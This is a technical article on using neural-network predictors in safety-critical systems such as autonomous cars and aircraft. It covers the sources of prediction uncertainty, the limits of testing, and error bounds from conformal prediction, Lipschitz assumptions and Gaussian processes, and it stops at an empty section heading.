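# Using learned predictors in safety-critical systems: error bounds, model-based compensation and the question of mechanistic explanation

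## Learned predictors in safety-critical systems and where their uncertainty comes from

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as a car's brakes, an aircraft's flight controls or the protection system of a nuclear reactor. For decades engineers built the software in these systems from rules and equations they wrote and could analyse. Many now add a learned predictor, a component, usually a neural network, that is fitted to examples and estimates something the rest of the system needs, such as where a vehicle is, where a pedestrian will be in two seconds or how the vehicle will respond to a command.

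Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, describe a transition from mathematically explicit systems, such as differential equations, to implicit ones based on data. Control engineers have established methods for proving that an explicit system will settle after a disturbance, but these proofs start from the system's equations, and a large neural network has none that a person can easily work with. One line of research leaves the network unchanged, bounds the error in its output, and uses explicit equations for the rest of the system to keep it safe within that bound. Critics would rather wait for a mechanistic explanation, an account of how the network's internal parts produce its outputs, before anyone relies on it where lives are at stake.

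### The closed loop

In a car driving through a town, one network might estimate the car's position in its lane from camera images, while another predicts a pedestrian's path over the next few seconds from her recent movements. A controller uses both outputs to steer and brake. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* presents this division into perception and control as common to many autonomous vehicles. The control half relies on well-established technology, as Luca Carlone of MIT points out in the article, but it acts on perception results that have no guarantees.

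The controller's commands move the car, which control engineers call the plant. The car's movement changes what the camera sees, and it may also change what the pedestrian does, since she is more likely to cross if the car slows down. In this closed loop, a prediction error, the difference between the predictor's output and the true value, can affect later predictions. Suppose the position network places the car 20 cm too far to the left. The controller steers right until the reported position is central, which leaves the real car 20 cm right of centre. The camera now has a slightly unusual view of the road, and the next estimate may be worse if the training images came mostly from well-centred cars. The loop can also absorb errors. If the camera takes thirty frames a second, one bad frame hardly moves a heavy car before good frames follow. Average accuracy on recorded images is therefore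 a poor guide to whether the car is safe.

### Where the errors come from

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into aleatoric, which comes from chance in the world, and epistemic, which comes from lack of knowledge. A pedestrian may stop to answer her phone, for example, and nothing in her last few steps would reveal it. More data can teach a network how often people cross in such a situation, but not what this pedestrian will do. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a driving network whose uncertainty about the right speed seemed to rise around unpredictable road users and traffic signals. The paper interprets this uncertainty as at least partly aleatoric, so more driving demonstrations would not eliminate it. That interpretation is plausible, though it rests on individual scenes rather than a controlled test. The predicted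 speeds also sometimes formed several separate peaks, which a single measure of spread hides. Averaging would be similarly misleading for the pedestrian, because she will either cross or wait, and the average of those two paths is one she will almost certainly not take.

Collecting more data reduces the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of wheel diameters, which a car needs to measure its speed precisely. The uncertainty about them is large just after the car starts, and measurements shrink it as the car drives. Similarly, a pedestrian predictor trained on few examples of children on scooters has high uncertainty about them, which more examples can reduce.

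More data and better training remove only some epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) distinguishes errors that vanish with unlimited data and ideal training from model bias, which remains until someone changes the modelling assumptions. For example, a predictor that can only output straight paths will mispredict people who turn, however many examples of turning are in its training data.

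Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions covered by the training data and those the system meets in use. For example, a network trained on footage of summer daylight may perform poorly on a winter evening. More summer footage will not help, so to improve the network, its developers have to notice that winter footage is missing and add it. Ullrich and colleagues warn that performance can fall rapidly outside the training conditions, and that signal noise, production tolerances and recalibration can be expected to cause small deviations in any physical system.

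The explicit model is also incomplete. A car's equations of motion include the grip of its tyres, which wet leaves reduce. *$\mathcal{L}_1$-DRAC* (2025), a paper on adaptive control, describes such errors in modelling a system's dynamics as perhaps the most significant source of distribution shift. When the car's motion differs from what the equations predict, it ends up in places and at speeds that the designers did not plan for, and random disturbances can make the difference larger. Engineers can reduce these errors by measuring the residual, the part of the car's behaviour that the equations leave out, and training a network to predict it, but only for the surfaces on which they drove.

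Errors can also come from the computer running the network, even when the network's parameters are fine. *Uncertainty Probing and Compensation in Safety-Critical Systems* lists variable computing time, hardware that malfunctions when hot, and cosmic rays that flip bits in memory. At 50 km/h a car travels 2.8 metres in a fifth of a second, so even a correct detection is out of date if it arrives that late. Measuring delays on the actual hardware helps with this problem, while adding training examples does not. The usual software checks can miss it. Avionics engineers use MC/DC, a criterion for whether tests have exercised every condition in a program's decisions. Neural networks score 100% on it, but the score means little because they contain hardly any such decisions.

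The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not firm. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) classifies a consistently miscalibrated sensor as a source of aleatoric uncertainty, while *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* treats miscalibration as a form of domain shift and hence epistemic. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* considers the distinction not crucial, because both kinds go into the same estimate of risk. That seems right for calculating the risk but less so for deciding what to do about it, since engineers can recalibrate a camera but can't remove the randomness in how pedestrians move.

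### Why testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

One could ignore all these categories, run the complete system for a long time and count the failures. The arithmetic sets a limit to this. Let $p$ be the probability of a failure in any one hour, and assume that it stays constant and that the hours are independent. The probability of $n$ hours without failure is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

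After $n$ hours with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the hourly rate $p$ that would give a 5% chance of no failures in that time. It satisfies $e^{-pn} = 0.05$, which gives $pn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so the limit is about $3/n$. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support only the claim that the rate is below about three failures per thousand hours.

Kalra and Paddock applied the exact version of this formula to cars in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. If deaths occur and the developer wants to estimate their rate to within 20%, the cars would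 have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet some 400 years.

Civil aviation has much stricter requirements. Some aircraft equipment must have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Demonstrating this by the $3/n$ rule takes three billion failure-free hours. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need about 340 years to accumulate them.

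In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli examined several apparent shortcuts to measuring reliability for NASA. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. They fitted such a trend to six programs from an earlier experiment. For one program, the trend reached the required reliability (a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission) only after 23 bugs were removed, and finding the 23rd alone would take around 340,000 years. Another shortcut is to test faster than real time. This can work for a system that receives one input a day, but a flight controller receives ten or more a second, and checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

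Computers have become far cheaper since then, and developers now simulate enormous amounts of driving and flying. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this eases the shortage of test hours. But the results then depend on the simulator and on the program that judges whether a run has passed, and either may be wrong. For example, the programmers or their data determine how often a simulated pedestrian steps off the kerb, and that rate may not match the real one.

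Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, close to the RAND figure of 275 million. In the company's comparison with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries and 95% fewer with serious injury or death. These differences are statistically significant, and the analysis uses crash reports that outsiders can check. So testing can establish a good deal about events as common as injuries. Deaths are rarer, and Waymo still does not report them separately because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. The mileage total also combines many software releases, whereas the $3/n$ rule assumes one unchanging system in unchanging conditions. None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

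A serious counterargument is that nobody begins testing in total ignorance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, show how to combine road miles with earlier evidence. Let $\theta$ be the developer's confidence, before any road testing, that the failure rate per mile is at or below some ambitious goal $\epsilon$. After $n$ miles without failure, the confidence that the rate is below a required level $p$ is at least

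$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

This is the most pessimistic result compatible with the developer's starting belief. Take $p$ as the human fatality rate, $\epsilon$ as a hundredth of it and $\theta$ as 90%. About 69 million clean miles then bring the confidence to 95%, a quarter of the RAND figure. (The two confidences do not mean quite the same thing. RAND's describes how severely the test would challenge a bad car, and this one is a probability that the car is good.)

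The argument now depends on where the 90% comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest that much of it could come from safety subsystems with a simple job, such as bringing the car to a safe stop. These subsystems need not contain any learned functions, and engineers can verify them by conventional means. This reasoning relies on the structure of the system, and road miles only add supporting evidence.

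### Bounding the error, then allowing for it

The methods that build such a structure all start with an error bound, a stated limit on how far the prediction can be from the truth. Engineers then use an explicit model to choose actions that are safe for every error within that bound. If the predictor outputs $\hat{y}$, the true value is $y$ and the bound is $b$, the controller must pick an action that is safe, according to the model, for every $y$ with $|y - \hat{y}| \le b$.

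Quanta Magazine illustrates this with a faulty speedometer. If a driver knows that it is never off by more than 5 mph, she can avoid speeding by keeping the needle 5 mph below the limit, even if she doesn't know what is wrong with the speedometer. In a 30 mph zone, she holds the needle at 25, and her true speed is between 20 and 30.

The car in the town can work the same way. Suppose the predicted position of the pedestrian is never off by more than 0.5 metres over the next two seconds, the car's own position is never off by more than 0.3 metres, and the car must keep at least 1 metre away from her. In the worst case, both errors make the gap look larger than it is, so the controller plans for a predicted gap of 1.8 metres. If she steps out, the car's stopping distance follows from the laws of motion. From 50 km/h, with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, it is 16 metres, plus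 2.8 metres if the computation may take a fifth of a second. On a wet road that allows only 4 metres per second squared, the 16 metres become 24. The explicit model therefore also needs bounds on grip and delay, and a guarantee that assumes a dry road does not hold in the rain.

An error bound may either always hold under stated assumptions or hold only with a given probability. Conformal prediction, for instance, derives the probabilistic kind from a predictor's errors on examples kept out of its training. At ten predictions a second, a bound that holds for 99% of predictions will fail about once every ten seconds. Showing that errors exceed the bound less than once in a billion predictions would still take about three billion examples. The scheme's advantage is that exceeding the bound once does not usually cause an accident by itself, and that the explicit part of the argument rests on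 proof rather than on counting crashes.

Serban, in *Designing Safety Critical Software Systems to Manage Inherent Uncertainty*, proposes handling the uncertainty of learned predictors in the architecture of the whole system. Engineers then have to ask how much uncertainty the system can tolerate, and people who are not machine-learning specialists can help answer that. A drone at high altitude cannot meet a bird, for example, so if its vision network reports one, the system can check the altimeter and reject the report. The paper sketches directions for such designs but does not work any of them out. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois has gone further with perception contracts, which specify how large a perception network's errors can be while the vehicle stays safe.

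### Correcting, tolerating and ignoring the error

The driver with the bad speedometer tolerates its error by leaving a margin. If she found that it always read 3 mph too high, she could subtract 3 instead. This correction doesn't require her to drive more slowly, but it works only on the predictable part of an error. In practice, people usually combine the two methods. If the speedometer reads 3 mph high, give or take 1, she subtracts 3 and keeps a margin of 1 mph instead of the 5 she needed before.

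Model-based compensation uses an explicit model to counter errors or to bound them in advance. The control method in *$\mathcal{L}_1$-DRAC* does both. Its feedback adapts to counter the difference between the real system and its equations, and its mathematical analysis bounds in advance how far the real system's distribution of states can deviate from the one the equations give. *Uncertainty Probing and Compensation in Safety-Critical Systems* proposes using a learning algorithm to cancel the difference in real time. Its early results are for a different task, finding inputs that make a computation slow, and cover only simple artificial functions. A learned corrector would also have its own error to bound.

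The alternative to both is to treat the prediction as exact, which control engineers call certainty equivalence. *Enhancing the Performance of Intelligent Control Systems*, an older survey by Herzallah, found that almost all the neural control methods of the time did this. In one example, the liquid level in a simulated tank follows a nonlinear equation with a random coefficient. A controller that treated its network's output as exact let the level grow without limit after 600 time steps, while two controllers that used estimates of the uncertainty kept it stable. One of them sampled many candidate commands and chose the one with the lowest sum of expected squared error and predicted variance. The uncertainty estimates may not explain the whole difference, because both stable controllers also had a forward model of the tank, which the first one lacked. Variance also does not bound the error,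 so a controller that minimises an expected loss may accept a small chance of a very large error.

Certainty equivalence persists partly because safety margins restrict what a system can do. If the error bound on a pedestrian's position is half a metre, the car gives her a little more room and drives on. If the bound is five metres, the car could not pass her on an ordinary street, and it would stop for everyone on the pavement.

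## Error bounds measured from data: conformal prediction and its limits

Engineers need to know how large the error in a pedestrian's predicted position can be before they can leave a margin for it. Many networks already output some measure of their own uncertainty, which would be convenient to use as the bound.

An image classifier gives each possible label a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1, as probabilities do. *Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2023) points out that nothing guarantees these scores are reliable, and that they may be badly overfitted to the training data. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes the outputs of modern deep networks as often overconfident, and adds that distribution shift makes their risk estimates worse.

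Designers can also train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. But five networks can agree on the pedestrian's position to within 10 cm and all be wrong when she turns, if they all learned from the same footage that people walk straight on. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its parameters instead of single values, which gives a spread of predictions. That spread is right only if the designers' assumptions about the parameters and the noise are right. All of these numbers are estimates of the error, and the true error can be much larger.

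*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) measured coverage, the probability that the true value lies inside the predicted region, for two versions of a network that predicts the paths of cars on highways. The paper labels the versions DE and MCD, which usually stand for deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation to a Bayesian neural network that takes little computation. Both versions deviated from the target coverage of 95%. After the researchers used conformal prediction to rescale the regions, based on examples kept out of training, coverage closely matched the target.

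### Split conformal prediction

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction, which Papadopoulos and colleagues first described in 2002. It works with any predictor and takes five steps:

1. Train the predictor on one part of the data, and keep $N$ other examples as calibration data.
2. Choose the share of misses to allow, $\alpha$.
3. Compute an error score for each calibration example, such as the distance in metres between the predicted and the true position.
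4. Sort the scores from smallest to largest, and take the one with rank $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$.
5. In use, draw a circle of radius $q$ around each new prediction.

The true position then lies inside the circle with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If no two scores are equal, this probability is also at most $1-\alpha+\frac{1}{N+1}$, so the circle is not much larger than necessary.

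Suppose the engineers have 99 calibration examples and allow a miss rate of 5%. The rank is $100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the radius is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 0.5 metres, they draw a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres around each prediction. They do not have to assume that the errors follow a bell curve. They also do not have to assume that the network is accurate, because a poor network gets a larger radius.

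If the rank comes out larger than $N$, no calibration score has that rank and the radius is infinite. To avoid this, as Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, show, engineers need

$$N \ge \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.05$ this is 19 examples. For an $\alpha$ of one in a million it is 999,999, and the radius is the largest error among them. A network that makes ten predictions a second produces a million predictions in about 28 hours, but successive predictions for the same pedestrian have nearly the same error and do not count as separate examples, so the engineers would need about a million separate encounters.

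With the plain distance as the score, every prediction gets the same radius, whether the pedestrian is an adult walking steadily or a child on a scooter. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) describes a score that divides each error by the spread $\hat{\sigma}(x)$, which here can be the network's own uncertainty estimate for that input. The radius is then $q \cdot \hat{\sigma}(x)$. If $q$ is 2.5, an adult with an estimated spread of 0.2 metres gets a radius of 0.5 metres, and a child with a spread of 0.6 metres gets 1.5 metres. The guarantee holds even if the spread estimates are bad, but the circles are then too large for some pedestrians and too small for others.

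A different score helps with the pedestrian who will either cross or wait. If the predictor outputs both paths and the score is the distance to the nearer one, the predicted region is two small circles, one around each path, instead of one large circle around their average.

### Why the ranking works

The guarantee relies on exchangeability, meaning that every order of the examples is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are the encounters in a fixed collection that has been randomly shuffled. Encounters from June followed by one from December generally are not, because the December encounter tends to differ from the rest.

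The proof is short. Put the new prediction's error together with the 99 calibration errors, and assume that no two are equal. Since every order is equally likely, the new error has a 1 in 100 chance of being the smallest, a 1 in 100 chance of being the second smallest, and so on. It is therefore among the 95 smallest with a probability of 95%. Being among the 95 smallest of all 100 amounts to being below the 95th smallest of the 99 calibration errors. (If the new error is below that value, at most 94 calibration errors are smaller than it. If it is above, at least 95 are.) The same reasoning for any $N$ gives

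$$\frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{N+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The formula has $N+1$ in it because the new error takes part in the ranking.

This proof does not depend on the network's internal workings, but the engineers must finish training before they use the calibration data. If they also trained the network on those examples, its errors on them would be unusually small, and new errors would tend to be larger than most of the calibration errors.

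### Coverage for the calibration set in hand

The 95% in this guarantee is an average over both new predictions and calibration sets. If many teams each collected 99 examples and computed a radius, some would happen to collect easy examples and get a radius that is too small, while others would get one that is larger than necessary. If the errors have a continuous distribution, a team's coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5, which has a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About one team in 40 has coverage below 90%.

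*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) notes that the usual guarantee controls only the mean of this distribution, while the lower tail determines how often a team gets too small a radius. This matters for a manufacturer, who has one calibration set and installs the resulting radius in every car. If that radius is too small, the whole fleet is affected, and driving more miles does not average out the error. More calibration data reduces the risk. With 1,000 examples the standard deviation falls to 0.7 points, and *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes how to calculate the number of examples needed from the beta distribution.

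Engineers can also ask for a stronger guarantee, that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$ over the draw of the calibration set. Vovk showed in 2012, as *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) recounts, that Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average of random values strays from its mean, gives a result of this kind. The recipe stays the same except that the level $1-\alpha$ becomes

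$$1-\alpha+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With $N=1{,}000$, $\alpha=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, the correction is $\sqrt{4.605/2000} \approx 0.048$, which raises the level from 0.95 to 0.998. The ordinary method would use the 951st smallest error as the radius. The corrected method uses roughly the 998th, or the 999th if one follows the formula strictly and counts an extra, infinite score. This radius is close to the largest error in the data, so one or two outliers can determine it.

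Most of this increase is unnecessary. The radius gives less than 95% coverage only if it lies below the true 95th percentile of the errors. If the radius is the $k$th smallest of the 1,000 calibration errors, this happens only if at least $k$ of them fall below that percentile. The number that fall below it follows a binomial distribution, and 966 is the smallest $k$ for which the probability of $k$ or more is at most 1%. The exact calculation leaves 34 calibration errors outside the radius, compared with one or two under Hoeffding's inequality.

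The difference between the Hoeffding and exact versions grows as $\alpha$ shrinks. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many examples each version needs for a finite radius at 95% confidence. For $\alpha = 0.001$, the Hoeffding version needs 1,499,866 examples and the exact version needs 2,995. The exact version needs about $3/\alpha$ examples, by the same arithmetic that limits road testing, so an $\alpha$ of one in a million requires about three million.

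Long and colleagues also measured coverage on nuScenes, a collection of drives recorded in Boston and Singapore. They predicted where each car would be in six seconds by assuming it would keep its speed and heading. They set both $\alpha$ and $\delta$ to 10% and repeated the experiment with 1,000 different calibration sets of 1,000 cars each.

| Method | Average coverage | Calibration sets that reached 90% | Average radius |
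|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 90.1% | 55% | 24.0 m |
| Exact binomial correction | 91.2% | 89% | 24.8 m |
| Hoeffding correction | 93.4% | 100% | 26.8 m |

The ordinary method met its coverage target on average, but 45% of the calibration sets fell below it. The exact correction raised the share of sets that met the target to about the intended 90% and added less than a metre to the radius, which seems well worthwhile for anything safety-critical. However, a radius of 24 metres is of little use on a town street. The predictor was a simple rule with a median error of 9.4 metres. A good network should do better, but conformal prediction only measures a predictor's errors and does not reduce them.

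Some researchers have also used the stronger guarantee to certify the probability that an entire system is safe. Coppola and Espinosa argue in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals* that this does not give valid safety guarantees. Conformal prediction starts from a chosen miss rate and finds a radius to match it, whereas engineers certifying a system start from a fixed limit, such as one metre of clearance, and want to know how often the system breaks it. Coppola and Espinosa recommend counting the failures in a number of independent trials and computing a standard confidence interval for the proportion that fail.

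### Bounding a whole path

A car that plans two seconds ahead at ten steps a second needs the pedestrian to be within the predicted bounds at all 20 steps. If the bounds at each step have 95% coverage separately, the chance that the pedestrian is outside them at least once could be anywhere from 5% to 100%, depending on how often the misses at different steps coincide.

One solution is to split $\alpha$ over the steps. Each of the 20 positions gets $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, so the chance of any miss is at most the sum, 5%. But each step needs at least $0.9975/0.0025 = 399$ calibration paths, and with exactly 399 the radius at every step is the largest error seen there. Splitting $\alpha$ also makes the radii larger than necessary when errors at different steps are correlated, as they usually are. A pedestrian who turns after half a second will be off her predicted path at all later steps, and the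 sum counts each of these misses separately.

Alternatively, the engineers can give each path a single score, its largest error over the 20 steps. Then the ordinary method applies with $\alpha = 0.05$, and 19 calibration paths are enough for a finite radius. With 399 paths, they would use the 380th smallest score instead of the largest.

Errors grow with time, so the largest error usually comes from the last step. A radius that suits two seconds ahead is far too big for a tenth of a second ahead. Researchers therefore divide the error at each step by a typical error for that step before taking the maximum. They estimate the typical errors from data outside the calibration set. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses a scaled score of this kind to cover all time steps and all surrounding road users at once.

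Calibrating each step separately at the full $\alpha$ gives no guarantee for the whole path, although the resulting plot looks as if it does. Long and colleagues show such a tube around a turning car. Its radius grows from about 1 metre at half a second to 27 metres at six seconds, and they warn that it gives no guarantee over the whole six seconds.

### When conditions change

Everything so far requires new examples to be exchangeable with the calibration data. Long and colleagues deliberately broke this condition by calibrating on cars that drove straight and testing on cars that turned. Coverage fell from the intended 90% to 66.9%, and none of the 1,000 calibration sets reached 90%. But calibrating in Boston and testing in Singapore hardly changed the errors, because the predictor assumed a constant speed and heading, so its errors depended on how cars moved and little on the city. A network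 that had learned what Boston's streets look like might have done worse in Singapore.

*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) reports better results for a learned predictor. After calibration on slow cars, the predictor had 99.8% coverage on fast cars against a target of 90%. However, fast cars follow straighter paths and are easier to predict, so this result is not enough to support the paper's conclusion that coverage never falls short under a change of speed. A radius calibrated on fast cars would be smaller and would probably fail to cover many slow cars. Exchangeable examples always have identical distributions, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, but the paper states that the guarantee needs exchangeability and not identical distributions.

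The same paper trained predictors on four pedestrian scenes at a time and tested them on a fifth, after calibrating on half of the data from that scene. Coverage averaged 90.9%. This is good evidence that a small amount of local data can correct a network's bounds in an unfamiliar place, but not that an old calibration set still works there.

When engineers have no fresh calibration data, they can choose among several remedies, each with its own assumptions.

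Weighted conformal prediction gives each calibration example a weight equal to how common its kind is in use divided by how common it is in the calibration data. If turning cars make up 5% of the calibration data but 20% of real traffic, each turning car gets a weight of 4 and each car driving straight gets about 0.84. According to Lindemann and colleagues, the original guarantee, averaged over calibration sets, still holds in full if only the mix of inputs changes, the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, and the engineers know these ratios. In practice, engineers usually have to estimate the ratios, and no weight can make up for snow if the calibration data contain none. When the shift comes from the system's own new behaviour, the ratios can be known exactly, as in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026), or engineers can recalibrate on data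 gathered under the new controller, as in *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025).

Adaptive conformal prediction needs no assumption about the data. It adjusts the allowed miss rate after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last prediction missed and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0095, which widens the next region, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore balances 19 hits, and over a long time the share of misses approaches 5%. No guarantee survives for any particular moment. When it starts to snow, the misses may all come in the first minute, before the radius has grown. Since the radius grows only after misses, this method is better suited to slow changes than to sudden ones.

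Robust conformal prediction enlarges the radius in advance to allow for a shift of limited size. In the simplest version, engineers assume that the shift moves every part of the error distribution by at most $\eta$ metres, and they add $\eta$ to the radius. In a more general version, they also allow a fraction $\rho$ of the errors to change by any amount, and raise the level from $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha+\rho$ to compensate. If the assumption is true, the guarantee still holds, and the corrections described earlier extend it to the particular calibration set used. The radius can become infinite if the assumed shift is too large.

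For the turning cars, Long and colleagues tried an $\eta$ of 8 metres. Coverage recovered to 91.8%, and the radius grew from 20 to 31 metres. But 8 metres was too small, because the 90th percentile of the errors was 20.2 metres for cars driving straight and 29.7 metres for turning cars, a shift of at least 9.5 metres. Coverage reached the target because the Hoeffding correction had added almost another 3 metres. The main difficulty with the robust method is that somebody has to choose the size of the shift before seeing it. Long and colleagues accept that none of these estimators is free of assumptions, and they list estimating the size of the shift from data as an open problem.

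### What average coverage can hide

Even with no shift at all, and a calibration set that is not unlucky, coverage is still an average over the situations a car meets. Suppose that 95% of pedestrians are adults who walk normally and 5% are children on scooters. A radius that covers 98% of the adults and 40% of the children has an average coverage of

$$0.95 \times 0.98 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 95.1\%.$$

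This satisfies a 95% guarantee, and it misses 60% of the children.

In a milder case from the nuScenes results, the ordinary radius for all cars together was 24.0 metres, but covering 90% of the turning cars takes 29.7 metres. Turning cars therefore had less than 90% coverage even though the calibration data included them, and higher coverage of the cars driving straight brought the overall figure up to 90%. Turning cars are also more likely to cross someone else's path.

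A bound on the average miss rate also limits the share of situations with a high miss rate. Let $m(x)$ be the miss rate in situation $x$. Its average is at most $\alpha$, so by Markov's inequality the share of situations with $m(x) \geq t$ is at most $\alpha/t$. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives bounds this way, and others from Cantelli's inequality. For $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 10% of situations can have a miss rate of one half or more. But the bound also allows the prediction to miss every time in 5% of situations, which could be the dangerous ones.

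If engineers know which groups matter, they can calibrate each one separately, and the guarantee then holds within each group. Each group must also meet the data requirement on its own. For $\alpha = 0.05$ they need at least 19 children on scooters, which means recording about 380 pedestrians if 5% of them are such children. For an $\alpha$ of one in a million they would need 999,999 children on scooters. The car must also recognise which group a pedestrian belongs to when it makes the prediction, probably with another network. For groups that nobody thought of, engineers can only look for places where coverage is low. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) treats measuring this gap in coverage as an essential part of using the method.

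Coverage also does not account for the size of a miss. A pedestrian one centimetre outside the circle counts the same as one five metres outside it. An extension called conformal risk control can instead bound an expected loss that gives larger errors more weight, but this bound also holds only on average.

Ideally, coverage would be 95% in each situation separately. Lindemann and colleagues explain that no method can guarantee this from data alone, unless there are only finitely many possible inputs or engineers make further assumptions. A network with continuous inputs, such as camera images, almost never receives exactly the same input twice. To say anything about the error on one particular image, engineers have to assume something about how the error can change between that image and the ones they have tested.

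## Error bounds proved from assumptions or from the network's weights

Suppose a network predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed. Engineers brake the car from 50 km/h on a test track and find that the prediction is off by 0.3 metres. This measurement alone does not bound the error at 54 km/h. But if they assume that the error changes by at most 0.05 metres per km/h, the error at 54 km/h is at most $0.3 + 0.05 \times 4 = 0.5$ metres.

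### Bounds from assumed smoothness

The largest rate at which a quantity can change is its Lipschitz constant. Let $e(x)$ be the size of the error for input $x$, and $L$ its Lipschitz constant. A measurement at $x_i$ then limits the error at every other input:

$$e(x) \le e(x_i) + L \cdot d(x, x_i),$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two inputs. Unlike a conformal bound, this holds for every speed and not just for 95% of cases, and it doesn't matter how often each speed comes up. If the engineers test every 10 km/h, no speed is more than 5 km/h from a test. If no measured error exceeds 0.3 metres, the error is at most 0.55 metres everywhere.

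Eleven tests spaced 10 km/h apart cover the range from 0 to 100 km/h. If the prediction also depends on the car's load, the slope of the road, the tyre temperature and the depth of water, testing every combination of eleven values for each of the five inputs takes $11^5 = 161{,}051$ tests. For a camera image with 150,000 numbers, covering the range of inputs by testing is impossible.

Justifying $L$ is harder. The error is the difference between the true and the predicted distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at most the sum of theirs. Engineers can calculate an upper limit on the network's constant by multiplying the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, but the product is often far too large. For the true distance, they need to derive the constant from physics. With a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, stopping distance rises by about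 0.7 metres per km/h near 54 km/h. If the engineers know only that neither distance changes faster than this rate, $L$ is 1.4, and the error limit at 54 km/h becomes 5.9 metres instead of 0.5. To justify the smaller constant, they would have to show that the two curves rise at nearly the same rate.

Measurements can show that an assumed $L$ is too small but never that it is large enough, because the steepest slope between any two of them is only a lower bound on $L$. For example, if the braking software switches modes at 52 km/h, the error may jump there, and tests at 50 and 60 km/h can miss it.

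### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a predictor that outputs both a best estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The deviation is small near the measurements and grows away from them, at a rate that depends on a function called the kernel, which describes how closely the values at two inputs are related. If the engineers fit a Gaussian process to the network's measured errors, and $f$ is the true error curve, they can use a bound of the form

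$$|f(x) - \mu(x)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

The multiplier $\beta$ comes from an assumption about the norm of $f$, a number that grows with the size of the curve and with how sharply it bends. If the norm is at most $B$ and the measurements are exact, $\beta = B$ is enough. With the common kernel $k(x,x') = e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$, $\ell = 10$ km/h and a single measurement at 50 km/h, the deviation is 0.38 at 54 km/h and almost 1 at 80 km/h. If $B = 0.5$ metres, the true error is within 0.19 metres of the estimate at 54 km/h. At 80 km/h it is within 0.5 metres, the same bound the engineers had assumed before measuring.

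Real measurements contain noise. A widely used version of the bound then sets

$$\beta = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise and $\gamma$ is the most information that this number of measurements could give about the curve. It holds at all inputs at once with probability $1-\delta$.

Critics object that nobody can learn $B$ from data. If a narrow spike is added between two measurements to a curve that fits them all, the new curve fits equally well, and its norm can be arbitrarily large. The measurements only show that the norm is at least that of the smoothest curve through them. Lipschitz constants have the same weakness, but they have physical units, so an engineer can compare 0.05 metres per km/h with the equations of the car. The norm depends on the chosen kernel and does not correspond to any measurable property of the car. With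 the kernel above, a single kink in the true curve makes the norm infinite. In practice, people often set $\beta$ to 2 or 3 without deriving it, which makes the result an estimate rather than a guarantee.

### Bounding a network's output from its weights

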